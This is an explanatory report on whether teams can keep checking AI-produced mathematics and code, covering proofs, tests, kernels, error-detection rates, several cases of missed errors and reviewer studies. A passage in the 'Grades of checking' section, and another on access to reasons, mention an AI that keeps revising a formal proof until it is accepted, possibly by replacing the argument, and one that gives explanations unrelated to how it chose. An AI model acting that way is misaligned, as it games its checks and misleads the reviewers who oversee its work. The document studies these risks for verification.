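# Keeping a team able to check AI-produced mathematics and code

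## What does it take to check a proof or a program?

Checking a piece of mathematics or software means finding out whether it does what its author claims. Mathematicians referee one another's papers, and programmers test code and read one another's changes. In both fields, reviewers could more or less keep up with the people producing the work, but AI systems have made that harder. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the accompanying machine-checkable proofs at 20.6 megabytes in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. A team that receives this much work has to decide what to read, what to run and what to take on trust.

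### Proofs, specifications, tests and reviews

An informal proof is an argument written for people. For example, here is a proof that the product of two even integers is even. The two integers can be written as 2j and 2k, where j and k are integers. Their product is 2 × (2jk), which is twice an integer and therefore even. Most published mathematics has this form and leaves some details to the reader. This proof, for instance, doesn't state the rules that allow the factors to be reordered.

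A formal proof leaves out nothing. It is a text in a computer language, so explicit that a program can check every step; the panellists of *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) remark that "a monkey grinding an organ" could do the checking. People write such proofs with the help of a program called a proof assistant. Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language, is the one behind most recent AI-produced formal proofs. An early edition of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* contains a close relative of the theorem above:

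`∀ m n : nat, even n → even (m * n)`

In words, the theorem is that for all natural numbers m and n, if n is even, then m × n is even. This isn't quite the same theorem. It is stronger in one respect, since only one factor has to be even, and weaker in another, since it excludes negative numbers and so doesn't cover −4 × 6. Lean still correctly accepts the proof.

That line is a specification, the precise statement of what a theorem says or what a program must do. For example, the specification of a function that identifies leap years is the calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A function that checks only divisibility by 4 is short and plausible, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100.

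A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. *Software Testing*, a chapter of SWEBOK, the software engineering profession's guide to its own knowledge, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain. It uses the word "oracle" for the person or mechanism that decides whether the program passes or fails. The faulty leap-year function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025 don't reveal the fault. Checking a finite set of cases can also mislead in mathematics. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

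Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". However, when the number of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them is a proof, an exception that the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* credits to Dijkstra himself. If a leap-year function will only ever receive years from 1901 to 2099, passing 199 tests, one for each year, proves it correct.

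In a code review, someone other than the author reads a change, often before it enters the shared code. Google requires this for almost every change. One engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it, and an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that it belongs there. A reviewer of the leap-year function might ask why the century rule is missing. The equivalent in mathematics is refereeing. A referee of the even-number proof would check that it uses two letters, j and k, because a proof with one letter would cover only an even number multiplied by itself.

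The last component is the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a formal proof is valid. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of the software can be elaborate and buggy, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. For the theorem about even numbers, the kernel determines which statement the proof object establishes and compares it with the statement the user wrote. The same kernel could check a proof that a leap-year function follows the calendar rule for every year. A user who runs the compiled function also has to trust the compiler, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*. Designers keep kernels short so that people can inspect them. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light, for example, has 430 lines, according to Thomas Hales's *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013). A kernel can still have bugs,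 which is one reason people write independent ones.

None of these tools detects the kind of mismatch shown by the two even-number theorems. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim (what the author states to readers), the artefact (what the tool runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but no kernel or test suite checks whether the artefact matches the claim. Someone who claimed the result for all integers but produced the Lean line above would receive a correct verdict about a different theorem.

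### Grades of checking

The least a team can do is trust the producer. Trust based on a track record can be reasonable, but it provides no information about the particular proof or program. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain innocent mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious group. This harsh label has some basis, because an AI system that keeps revising a formal translation until Lean accepts it is working towards acceptance, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that replacing the author's argument can achieve this as well as translating it.

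Sampling means reading a part and inferring the rest. Suppose a program has 100 functions, 5 of them faulty, and a reviewer reads 10 at random and recognises any fault in them. The chance of finding at least one faulty function is about 42%. If only one function is faulty, the chance drops to 10%. So sampling gives a fair idea of average quality but often misses rare defects. This is a particular problem for proofs, because a single false step invalidates the proof if the conclusion depends on it.

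The main attraction of testing a program's outputs is that the tester does not need to understand how the program works. The tester does need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct, and testing can only expose a fault that some test input triggers. SWEBOK distinguishes a fault, which is a defect in the code, from a failure, which is misbehaviour that someone can observe, and warns that some faults never show up as failures.

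Checking each step catches errors that tests miss, such as a line of code that would fail in 2100 or an inference that doesn't follow. For a formal proof, the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. A person reading an informal proof or a program does this imperfectly, and because they follow the author's reasoning, they can easily overlook a case the author never considered. Even when every step is correct, the theorem proved may not be the one intended.

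The grade that takes the most work is to redo the proof or program from the specification without looking at the first attempt. Programmers do something similar in back-to-back testing, where they run two variants of a program on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. This can expose a mistaken approach that a reader of the original would have accepted, but it can't expose a mistake that both attempts share. If two programmers both believe that every fourth year is a leap year, both of their programs will wrongly count 1900 as one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes the same point about running several independent kernels, comparing them to overlapping circles where the user still has to trust the area they all share.

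### Why some checks are cheap

Which of these grades is practical for a team depends heavily on the task. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying the primes in order fails 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives Sudoku and the Eight Queens puzzle (placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another) as cases where the search is long and the check is trivial.

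Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls such checks bounded. His example from university mathematics is the eigenvector, a vector that a given matrix only stretches or shrinks. Finding one takes some algebra, but a student who could never have found it can confirm it by multiplying the matrix by the vector and checking whether the result is a multiple of that vector.

Even when one claim is easy to check, a similar claim may not be, and it is easy to overlook the difference. You can check that a small circuit works by testing it, but to confirm that no smaller circuit works, you have to rule out every smaller circuit. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the record, found with the help of OpenAI models, is 88 gates (the elementary components of a logic circuit). The two-page note announcing the record doesn't claim that 88 is the minimum, and nobody should read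 it that way. The paper's own project is a clearer example of the difference, because three independent layers of verification covered the constructions while 121 claims of optimality relied on a solver's output alone.

Osano calls the checks at the far end unbounded. These are checks of whether a model suits the process it describes, or whether a proof step is valid and not just plausible. He argues that they take essentially the competence needed to do the work, "and often more". "Often more" is probably too strong for long proofs, because a referee needs the author's command of the techniques but doesn't have to come up with the idea.

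Work on turning informal proofs into formal ones gives some support to the rest of the argument. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) reports that three formalisations were roughly 13, 21 and 25 times the length of the published originals, largely because the originals left so many intermediate arguments unstated. A person who checks the informal version needs the competence to supply those arguments in their head.

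Checking a program takes similar work. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a person checking an AI system's code has to work out the intended computation, trace the code against it, and judge whether each difference is a harmless variant or an error. People who write the code themselves do this thinking as they write.

Design decisions are harder still to check. Suppose a program records the time of each transaction by the local clock, and every test passes. On the autumn night when the clocks go back, two transactions an hour apart receive the same time, and the order of events is lost. No single line is wrong, and a reviewer will object only if they could have foreseen the problem as the designer. Security can be even harder to check, and checking it can take more work than writing the code, because ruling out vulnerabilities in code written in an afternoon may require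 a full audit.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Checkers, human or automatic, can miss real errors or reject correct work, so measuring their accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it wrongly rejects. If a reviewer rejects 80 of 100 faulty items and 5 of 100 sound ones, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

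A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, but the false-alarm rate is also 100%, so the team learns nothing about any item. A reviewer who rejects on a coin toss gets about 50% on both. When the two rates are equal, a rejection is no evidence of a fault, because sound work is just as likely to be rejected as faulty work. A report that a tool or person "catches 95% of errors" is therefore nearly meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

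The share of items that are faulty also matters. In the example, 115 items get through and 20 of them are faulty, about one in six. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 items of which only 20 are faulty, they catch 16, let 4 through, and wrongly reject 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 4 of the 935 accepted items are faulty, but about three in four rejections are false alarms. A team that spends its days on false alarms will be tempted to stop looking into them.

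Both rates also belong to a particular kind of error. A team may catch nearly every missing century rule and hardly any security hole. So its verification capacity, meaning its ability to detect a specified kind of error without its usual automated checker, is really a list of abilities with a different figure for each kind. (An automated checker is any tool that judges work, from a test suite to an AI reviewer.)

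### Too little time, too little skill, no access to the reasons

A low detection rate can have different causes. The most obvious is lack of time. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists among the events of July 2026 a formal proof of 1.2 million lines about the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. At ten seconds a line, reading the proof would take over 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Lean's kernel checks formal proofs, so people don't have to read them line by line. People still have to read a large program that has no formal proof, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* warns that they skim under a deadline. More reviewers or less work would solve this problem.

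Neither would help a team that lacks the skill. One of OpenAI's ten results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which belongs to the theory of von Neumann algebras, a specialised branch of analysis. The formal statement, without its proof, is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person. But it contains 22 definitions written specially for it, and somebody has to compare each with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that this would take days for a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently. It is hard to see how extra hours would help a reader who doesn't know the algebra. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates often misjudged purported proofs, and some judged them by format and the use of symbols.

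Some reviewers have enough time and the right training but still can't check the work, because they don't have access to the reasons behind it. Suppose a pricing program multiplies every quote by 0.37. The arithmetic is correct and the code is clear, but whether 0.37 is the right number depends on something that isn't in the code. At Google, reviewers routinely ask authors why they made a change in a particular way. An AI system may leave no record of its reasons, or may later give an explanation that has little to do with how it chose the number. A reader has the same problem when a solver reports that no smaller circuit exists but gives no proof.

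Sometimes people can reconstruct the reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the expected answer to the unit distance problem. The same day, Noga Alon and four other mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument, which they had understood and verified themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. That took five people who knew the field and were willing to put other work aside. A team without such people may well find that another month doesn't help, even though it had blamed a lack of time.

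## How have errors in delegated mathematics and code gone unnoticed?

Mathematicians often cite theorems without going through the proofs, and programmers almost never read the code of the programs they install. They assume that other people, or a set of tests, checked the work. In the seven cases below, that assumption was wrong or the check was weaker than people thought. Two of the cases, from mathematics before AI systems could write proofs, show how long an error can go unnoticed by specialists.

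### Two errors in Vladimir Voevodsky's papers

In his 2014 talk *Univalent Foundations*, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described two errors in his published work. By then he had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

One error was in a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov announced in a two-page paper in 1990 and then published at greater length. The theorem concerned homotopy types, which capture the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching. Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids could describe them, and Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to have made this idea rigorous and proved it. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper whose argument implied that their main result was false. Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's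 paper.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't show which step of their proof was wrong. Other mathematicians therefore had two papers that contradicted each other and no easy way to tell which contained the mistake. According to the magazine Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years but made little progress.

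Voevodsky also blamed mathematicians' habit of trusting one another based on reputation. He and Kapranov both had strong reputations by 1998. Simpson's paper raised enough doubt that other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge the authors. Quietly avoiding the theorem protected specialists, but it didn't help outsiders who hadn't seen Simpson's preprint. On Voevodsky's *Publications* page at the Institute for Advanced Study, where he worked, the entry for the 1990 paper now includes a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

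The other error went unnoticed for about seven years. "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky wrote in 1992/93, was the basis for his and his colleagues' approach to motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999/2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He couldn't rescue the lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006.

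A seminar may not check a paper thoroughly, because people who study a paper to use it probably read it differently from someone trying to verify each line. Voevodsky's own explanation was that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is by a trusted author, is hard to check, and resembles arguments known to be correct.

Voevodsky, Andrei Suslin and Eric Friedlander had relied on that paper before anyone noticed its error, partly to avoid using a lemma that Spencer Bloch had published in 1986 with a faulty proof. Suslin found the fault in Bloch's proof soon after publication, but the repair, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, didn't become public until 1993.

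### Formal statements that people had already reviewed

These experiences led Voevodsky to proof assistants. But people can also make mistakes when they translate a theorem into a formal statement. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems by hand from 50 papers in a leading journal and reviewed the translations. They then had Claude Fable 5 look for discrepancies, followed by GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra and then Claude Fable 5 again.

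The AI systems found nothing mathematically significant in 32 of the 50. In 11 they found mistakes in the translation, which the team confirmed and corrected. In the other 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

A competent reviewer can easily miss such errors. A mathematician who writes that (x/n) × n = x assumes that n isn't zero. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so a formal version without that condition is false when n is zero and x is not. A reviewer who knows what the theorem is supposed to say can mentally supply the condition without noticing that it is missing from the formal version.

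The errors did no harm here because the team corrected them before releasing the dataset, but similar errors do reach the public elsewhere. FormalConjectures, a public repository, held 3,604 formal statements on 2 October 2026, and by then its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to mistranslations. Such mistakes are therefore common, though the share of statements that were wrong may be lower than one in seven, since a single statement can need several corrections.

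### A bug that passed every check at Anthropic

In early March 2026, the AI company Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming assistant, Claude Code, was giving worse answers. By 14 April, Fortune had covered the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic published its findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the decline to three separate changes, one of which contained a bug.

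Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, to save users money, Anthropic changed the program to discard old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep discarding it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tool. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

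This change had passed review by people and automated tools, unit tests (which exercise small parts of a program separately), end-to-end tests of the whole product, and automated verification. Anthropic's own staff had also been using the product.

None of this exposed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a test has to create on purpose. Anthropic was also running two unrelated experiments that made the bug harder to find. One, on its internal servers, changed how the system queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days. It credits the users who sent specific, reproducible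 examples.

Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty change, so the case is evidence about how well a large set of checks works, not about the quality of AI-written code.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again, this time with access to related code stored elsewhere. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model, Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic tested only one change, which it already knew to be faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

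The other two changes worked as intended, and the problem was in what Anthropic had measured. On 4 March, it reduced how much the model reasons by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, which it judged a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that performance fell by 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

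The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty with three earlier bugs, from August and September 2025, which users also reported early.

### A mistake that survived twelve rounds of AI review

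In 2026, a paper claimed to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. People had read an earlier version of the paper, and AI systems had reviewed it 12 times, without noticing one of its mistakes. The mistake was found with OSVerify, a checking program described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The reviewing systems included some of the most capable models available. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify was running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

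If each of the twelve reviews had an independent 20% chance of catching the mistake, there was a 93% chance that at least one would catch it. So either the chance per review was much lower than 20%, or the reviews were far from independent and kept missing the mistake for the same reason. A team can't tell which from the number of reviews alone.

OSVerify first prompts a model to suggest possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in smaller parts. A second step checks each suggestion separately against the full proof to determine whether the error is real and serious enough to matter. Nie and colleagues chose this design because they expected confirming a particular error to be easier than finding one. The dispute over the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem fits this idea quite well, since Simpson couldn't point to a particular step for others to check.

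Nie and colleagues, including Liu, were testing their own tool. In their account of the Manin paper, they don't say how many false suggestions OSVerify made.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Liu, an unreleased model produced them after attempting about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts have no named human authors. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

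OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation among the changes, so not every revision dealt with a serious error.

Much of OpenAI's release of mathematical manuscripts had not been properly checked. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about half. OpenAI had been more careful in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical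 computer science* came with a formal proof for every result. It had also already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that the company should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

It isn't clear who found the sign error. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. A later Infobae article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI and outsiders noticed the error at about the same time. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September in its file name. If that is when the model wrote it, the error lasted about 19 days, all but one of them inside the company.

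Since then, readers outside OpenAI have worked through small parts of the collection. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, found 7 of them relevant, and noted that only one had a formal proof. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups and corrected some statements, hypotheses and counts, but does not claim to have certified the proofs. Others gave up earlier. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the manuscripts unreadable, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Readers must also check formal proofs against the papers they accompany, because the two may not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September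 result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presented as solving a central problem in its area, and report nontrivial mistakes in all 11. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes, which human experts confirmed. Liu identifies the preprints as part of the October release. After revision, the main conclusion of every paper still held. This resembles what happened to Voevodsky's lemma, where the argument was wrong as written but the results that people wanted from it survived. That may reassure readers who care only whether a theorem is true, but it gives less reassurance to those who want to reuse the intermediate lemmas.

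### What the cases have in common

The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Work | Check that people relied on | How long the error lasted | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem | The authors' own re-examination, and their reputations | 8 years until the counterexample, 23 until Voevodsky accepted it | Carlos Simpson |
| Lemma in "Cohomological Theory" | Study in several seminars | About 7 years | Voevodsky, while Deligne checked his lectures |
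| 11 of 50 formal statements | Review by people | Until an audit before release | AI systems |
| Claude Code bug | Code reviews, tests and use by staff | 15 days | Users, then Anthropic |
| Manin constant paper | Human readers and 12 AI reviews | Until a later version | OSVerify |
| Three withdrawn manuscripts | OpenAI's internal checks | About 19 days | OpenAI or outside experts |
| Eleven OpenAI preprints | OpenAI's internal models | Not reported | OSVerify |

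In most of these cases, the person or tool that found the error did something earlier checkers had not. Deligne verified every step of an argument that others had studied in order to use it. Customers left Claude Code idle for an hour, and OSVerify went through a proof in pieces. The Manin case, where an older model succeeded after newer ones had failed, suggests that a change of method can matter more than the checker's skill, though the finders may also have been better at checking. A team that has checked something twice in the same way would probably do better to try a different check than to repeat the old one.

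The checkers were also often not independent enough of whoever produced the work. Kapranov and Voevodsky judged an objection to their own theorem. Anthropic's staff mostly used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and the company has since said that more staff will use the public version. OpenAI used the same model to find the arguments for the ten August results, to help people write the manuscripts and to produce the formal proofs. Lean's kernel provides a separate check only on the formal proofs.

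In two of the cases, warnings came early but people couldn't act on them. Simpson could say that a theorem was false but not where its proof failed, and users could say that Claude Code had become worse but not under what conditions. Both complaints were correct, or largely so, but each had a plausible alternative explanation, since Simpson might have made the mistake and some users are always unhappy. Anthropic was helped by a report specific enough for someone else to reproduce.

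Readers did not check Voevodsky's paper closely because they trusted him and the argument looked familiar. By contrast, many of OpenAI's manuscripts are so hard to read that mathematicians put them aside. Fewer people will build on unreadable work, which limits the harm from its errors, but those errors may also remain uncorrected for longer.

Finally, a single error can damage a good deal of other work. One wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts, and Townsend said he wasn't surprised that it had spread. Checking a manuscript line by line won't necessarily reveal a mistake in a result it cites and relies on.

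### Why the cases give no failure rate

Dividing the number of known errors by the amount of work does not give a reliable error rate. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days, while all 11 preprints that Nie and colleagues examined contained mistakes. If Liu is right about where the preprints came from, both figures describe the same release.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of papers, because 11 papers on central problems aren't a random sample. The two figures also count different things, since a mistake that leaves the main conclusion standing might or might not lead to a revision. But much of the gap may reflect how hard someone looked for errors. Suppose that all 17 changes corrected real errors. Then about 19 manuscripts were faulty if OpenAI's checks caught 90% of the faulty ones, and 170 were faulty if the checks caught only 10%. The record of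 corrections doesn't show what the actual rate was.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He knows the field and his guess is sensible, but it is not based on a count of errors.

Comparing how long errors last is just as unreliable. The error in "Cohomological Theory" took seven years to surface. If one of OpenAI's manuscripts contains an error equally hard to find, it won't surface until about 2033. The only known errors in that release so far are those that people or programs found within weeks, so AI-produced errors are bound to look short-lived.

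Which errors become known depends on who checks the work and who reports the mistakes. People check famous results more than obscure ones. Anthropic chose to publish a detailed account of its bug, and Voevodsky to describe his mistakes in public, but other companies and mathematicians may have said nothing about theirs. People also often stop looking for errors once work is published. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, notes that earlier projects of this kind focused mostly on new manuscripts.

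To estimate a failure rate, a team would have to take a random sample of the work, check all of it the same way, and know how many errors that check misses. Of the seven cases, the formal statements from the *Annals* come closest to this. The AI audit covered all 50, including those that nobody suspected, and found mistakes in 22% of the translations that people had already reviewed. This is a minimum, because the audit may have missed some. The audit also doesn't show what share of the mistakes the human reviewers caught, because nobody reported how many they had found before the audit.

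## How reliably do competent people catch errors in AI-produced work?

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss errors more accurately than the cases above, because researchers who know where the errors are can count the ones reviewers miss. Most participants in the studies below were qualified for the work, so lack of skill is not the main explanation for what they missed.

### Reviewers before AI

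Even when people write the code, any single check misses many faults. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives average detection rates of 25% for unit testing, 35% for function testing and 45% for integration testing, which runs several parts of a program together. Code inspections, in which trained reviewers go through a program by a set procedure, find an average of 60%. If these four checks missed faults independently, about 11% of faults would get past all of them. The real share is probably higher, because a fault that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in another.

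These averages come from older projects and don't measure false alarms. Most code review today is much lighter than a formal inspection, so it probably catches less than 60% of errors.

In a controlled experiment published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by testing it. Reading was best for finding faults in how parts of a program connect, while tests based on the specification were best for finding faults in the order of a program's steps. When asked what share of the faults they had found, people who read the code gave the most accurate estimates and those who tested against the specification gave the least accurate. A team that relies on specification-based tests may therefore misjudge how many faults it is missing.

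Referees in mathematics have no tests to run, and finding errors is only part of their job. They also advise an editor, usually without pay, on whether a result is new and worth publishing. Voevodsky's papers showed that a specialist can do all this without checking every line.

### The First Proof experiment

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less that nobody had put online. They invited anyone to try the questions on an AI system and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

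The organisers didn't grade the results, so there is no official list of the solutions that failed. Participants discussed the results in an online forum. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but later accepted that it was wrong.

Knowing a correct proof didn't make grading easy, because a question can have several valid proofs and an expert has to follow the one submitted. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". They also couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had helped.

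For the second round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a much stricter procedure. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees, who didn't know which system had produced which solution. Two or three referees assessed each of the 39 solutions, giving most weight to correctness. The editors then reached these verdicts:

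| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors or missing citations that are easy to fix | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the approach | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one in the top two rows. A referee who found a mathematical error could recommend minor revisions only if confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. This rule is a sensible way to save time when the author is a specialist, but is riskier when an AI system makes the correction.

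Some of the rejected solutions were easy to dismiss. Two tried to prove the opposite of the truth, and several were openly incomplete, but others looked finished. In geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived its answer in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. In a problem about random processes, the same system cited a result that holds almost everywhere (with negligible exceptions) and used it as if it held everywhere. The editors said a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

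Correct solutions could also be slow to check. One referee found nothing wrong with a proof in lattice theory but called it "quite difficult to check line-by-line". In another field, a solution presented a claim as known, and referees spent a lot of time on it. They concluded that the claim was probably true but wasn't in the literature, and that proving it would take substantial work.

The experiment measured the AI systems and not the referees, since nobody could count errors that every referee missed. The conditions were also unusually favourable for checking, because no solution was longer than 12 pages, the organisers chose specialists for each problem, and a human proof already existed. Even so, 39 solutions took 30 referees. At that ratio, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. By comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers to all ten problems cost only $117 to produce.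 The systems used models that were public in May 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to find.

### What fluent writing hides

Several referees noticed that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones, sometimes only referring to "standard arguments". One rejected solution was generally clear but had a vague paragraph with irrelevant citations in place of its most crucial step.

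In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) explains why AI polishing can make a proof harder to read critically. When people struggle with part of a proof, they usually leave traces in the text, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces "natural friction" and argues that they show readers where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the whole text can remove them along with the typos, so that easy and difficult steps look alike.

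A referee with limited time has to guess where an error is likely. Uniform prose makes that guess harder, and a text that gives most space to the easy steps can make it worse. Tao is drawing on experience here, not on an experiment. The First Proof reports only partly support him, because referees also complained of clumsy or confusing AI solutions, which at least look as if they need careful reading. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 calls for mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, and this would warn a referee that the usual traces may be missing.

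### When the work doubles and the reviewers don't

Programmers have begun to face this shortage of attention in their daily work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, or accepted changes to shared code, per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

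Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of the increase, and the researchers' cautious estimate of its effect is a factor of 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

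The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading. Together, the growth in volume and the fall in comments suggest that the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. Some reviewers who approved without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong.

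Reviewers at this company don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Similarly, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covers drew more comments than those written by people, although they merged faster.

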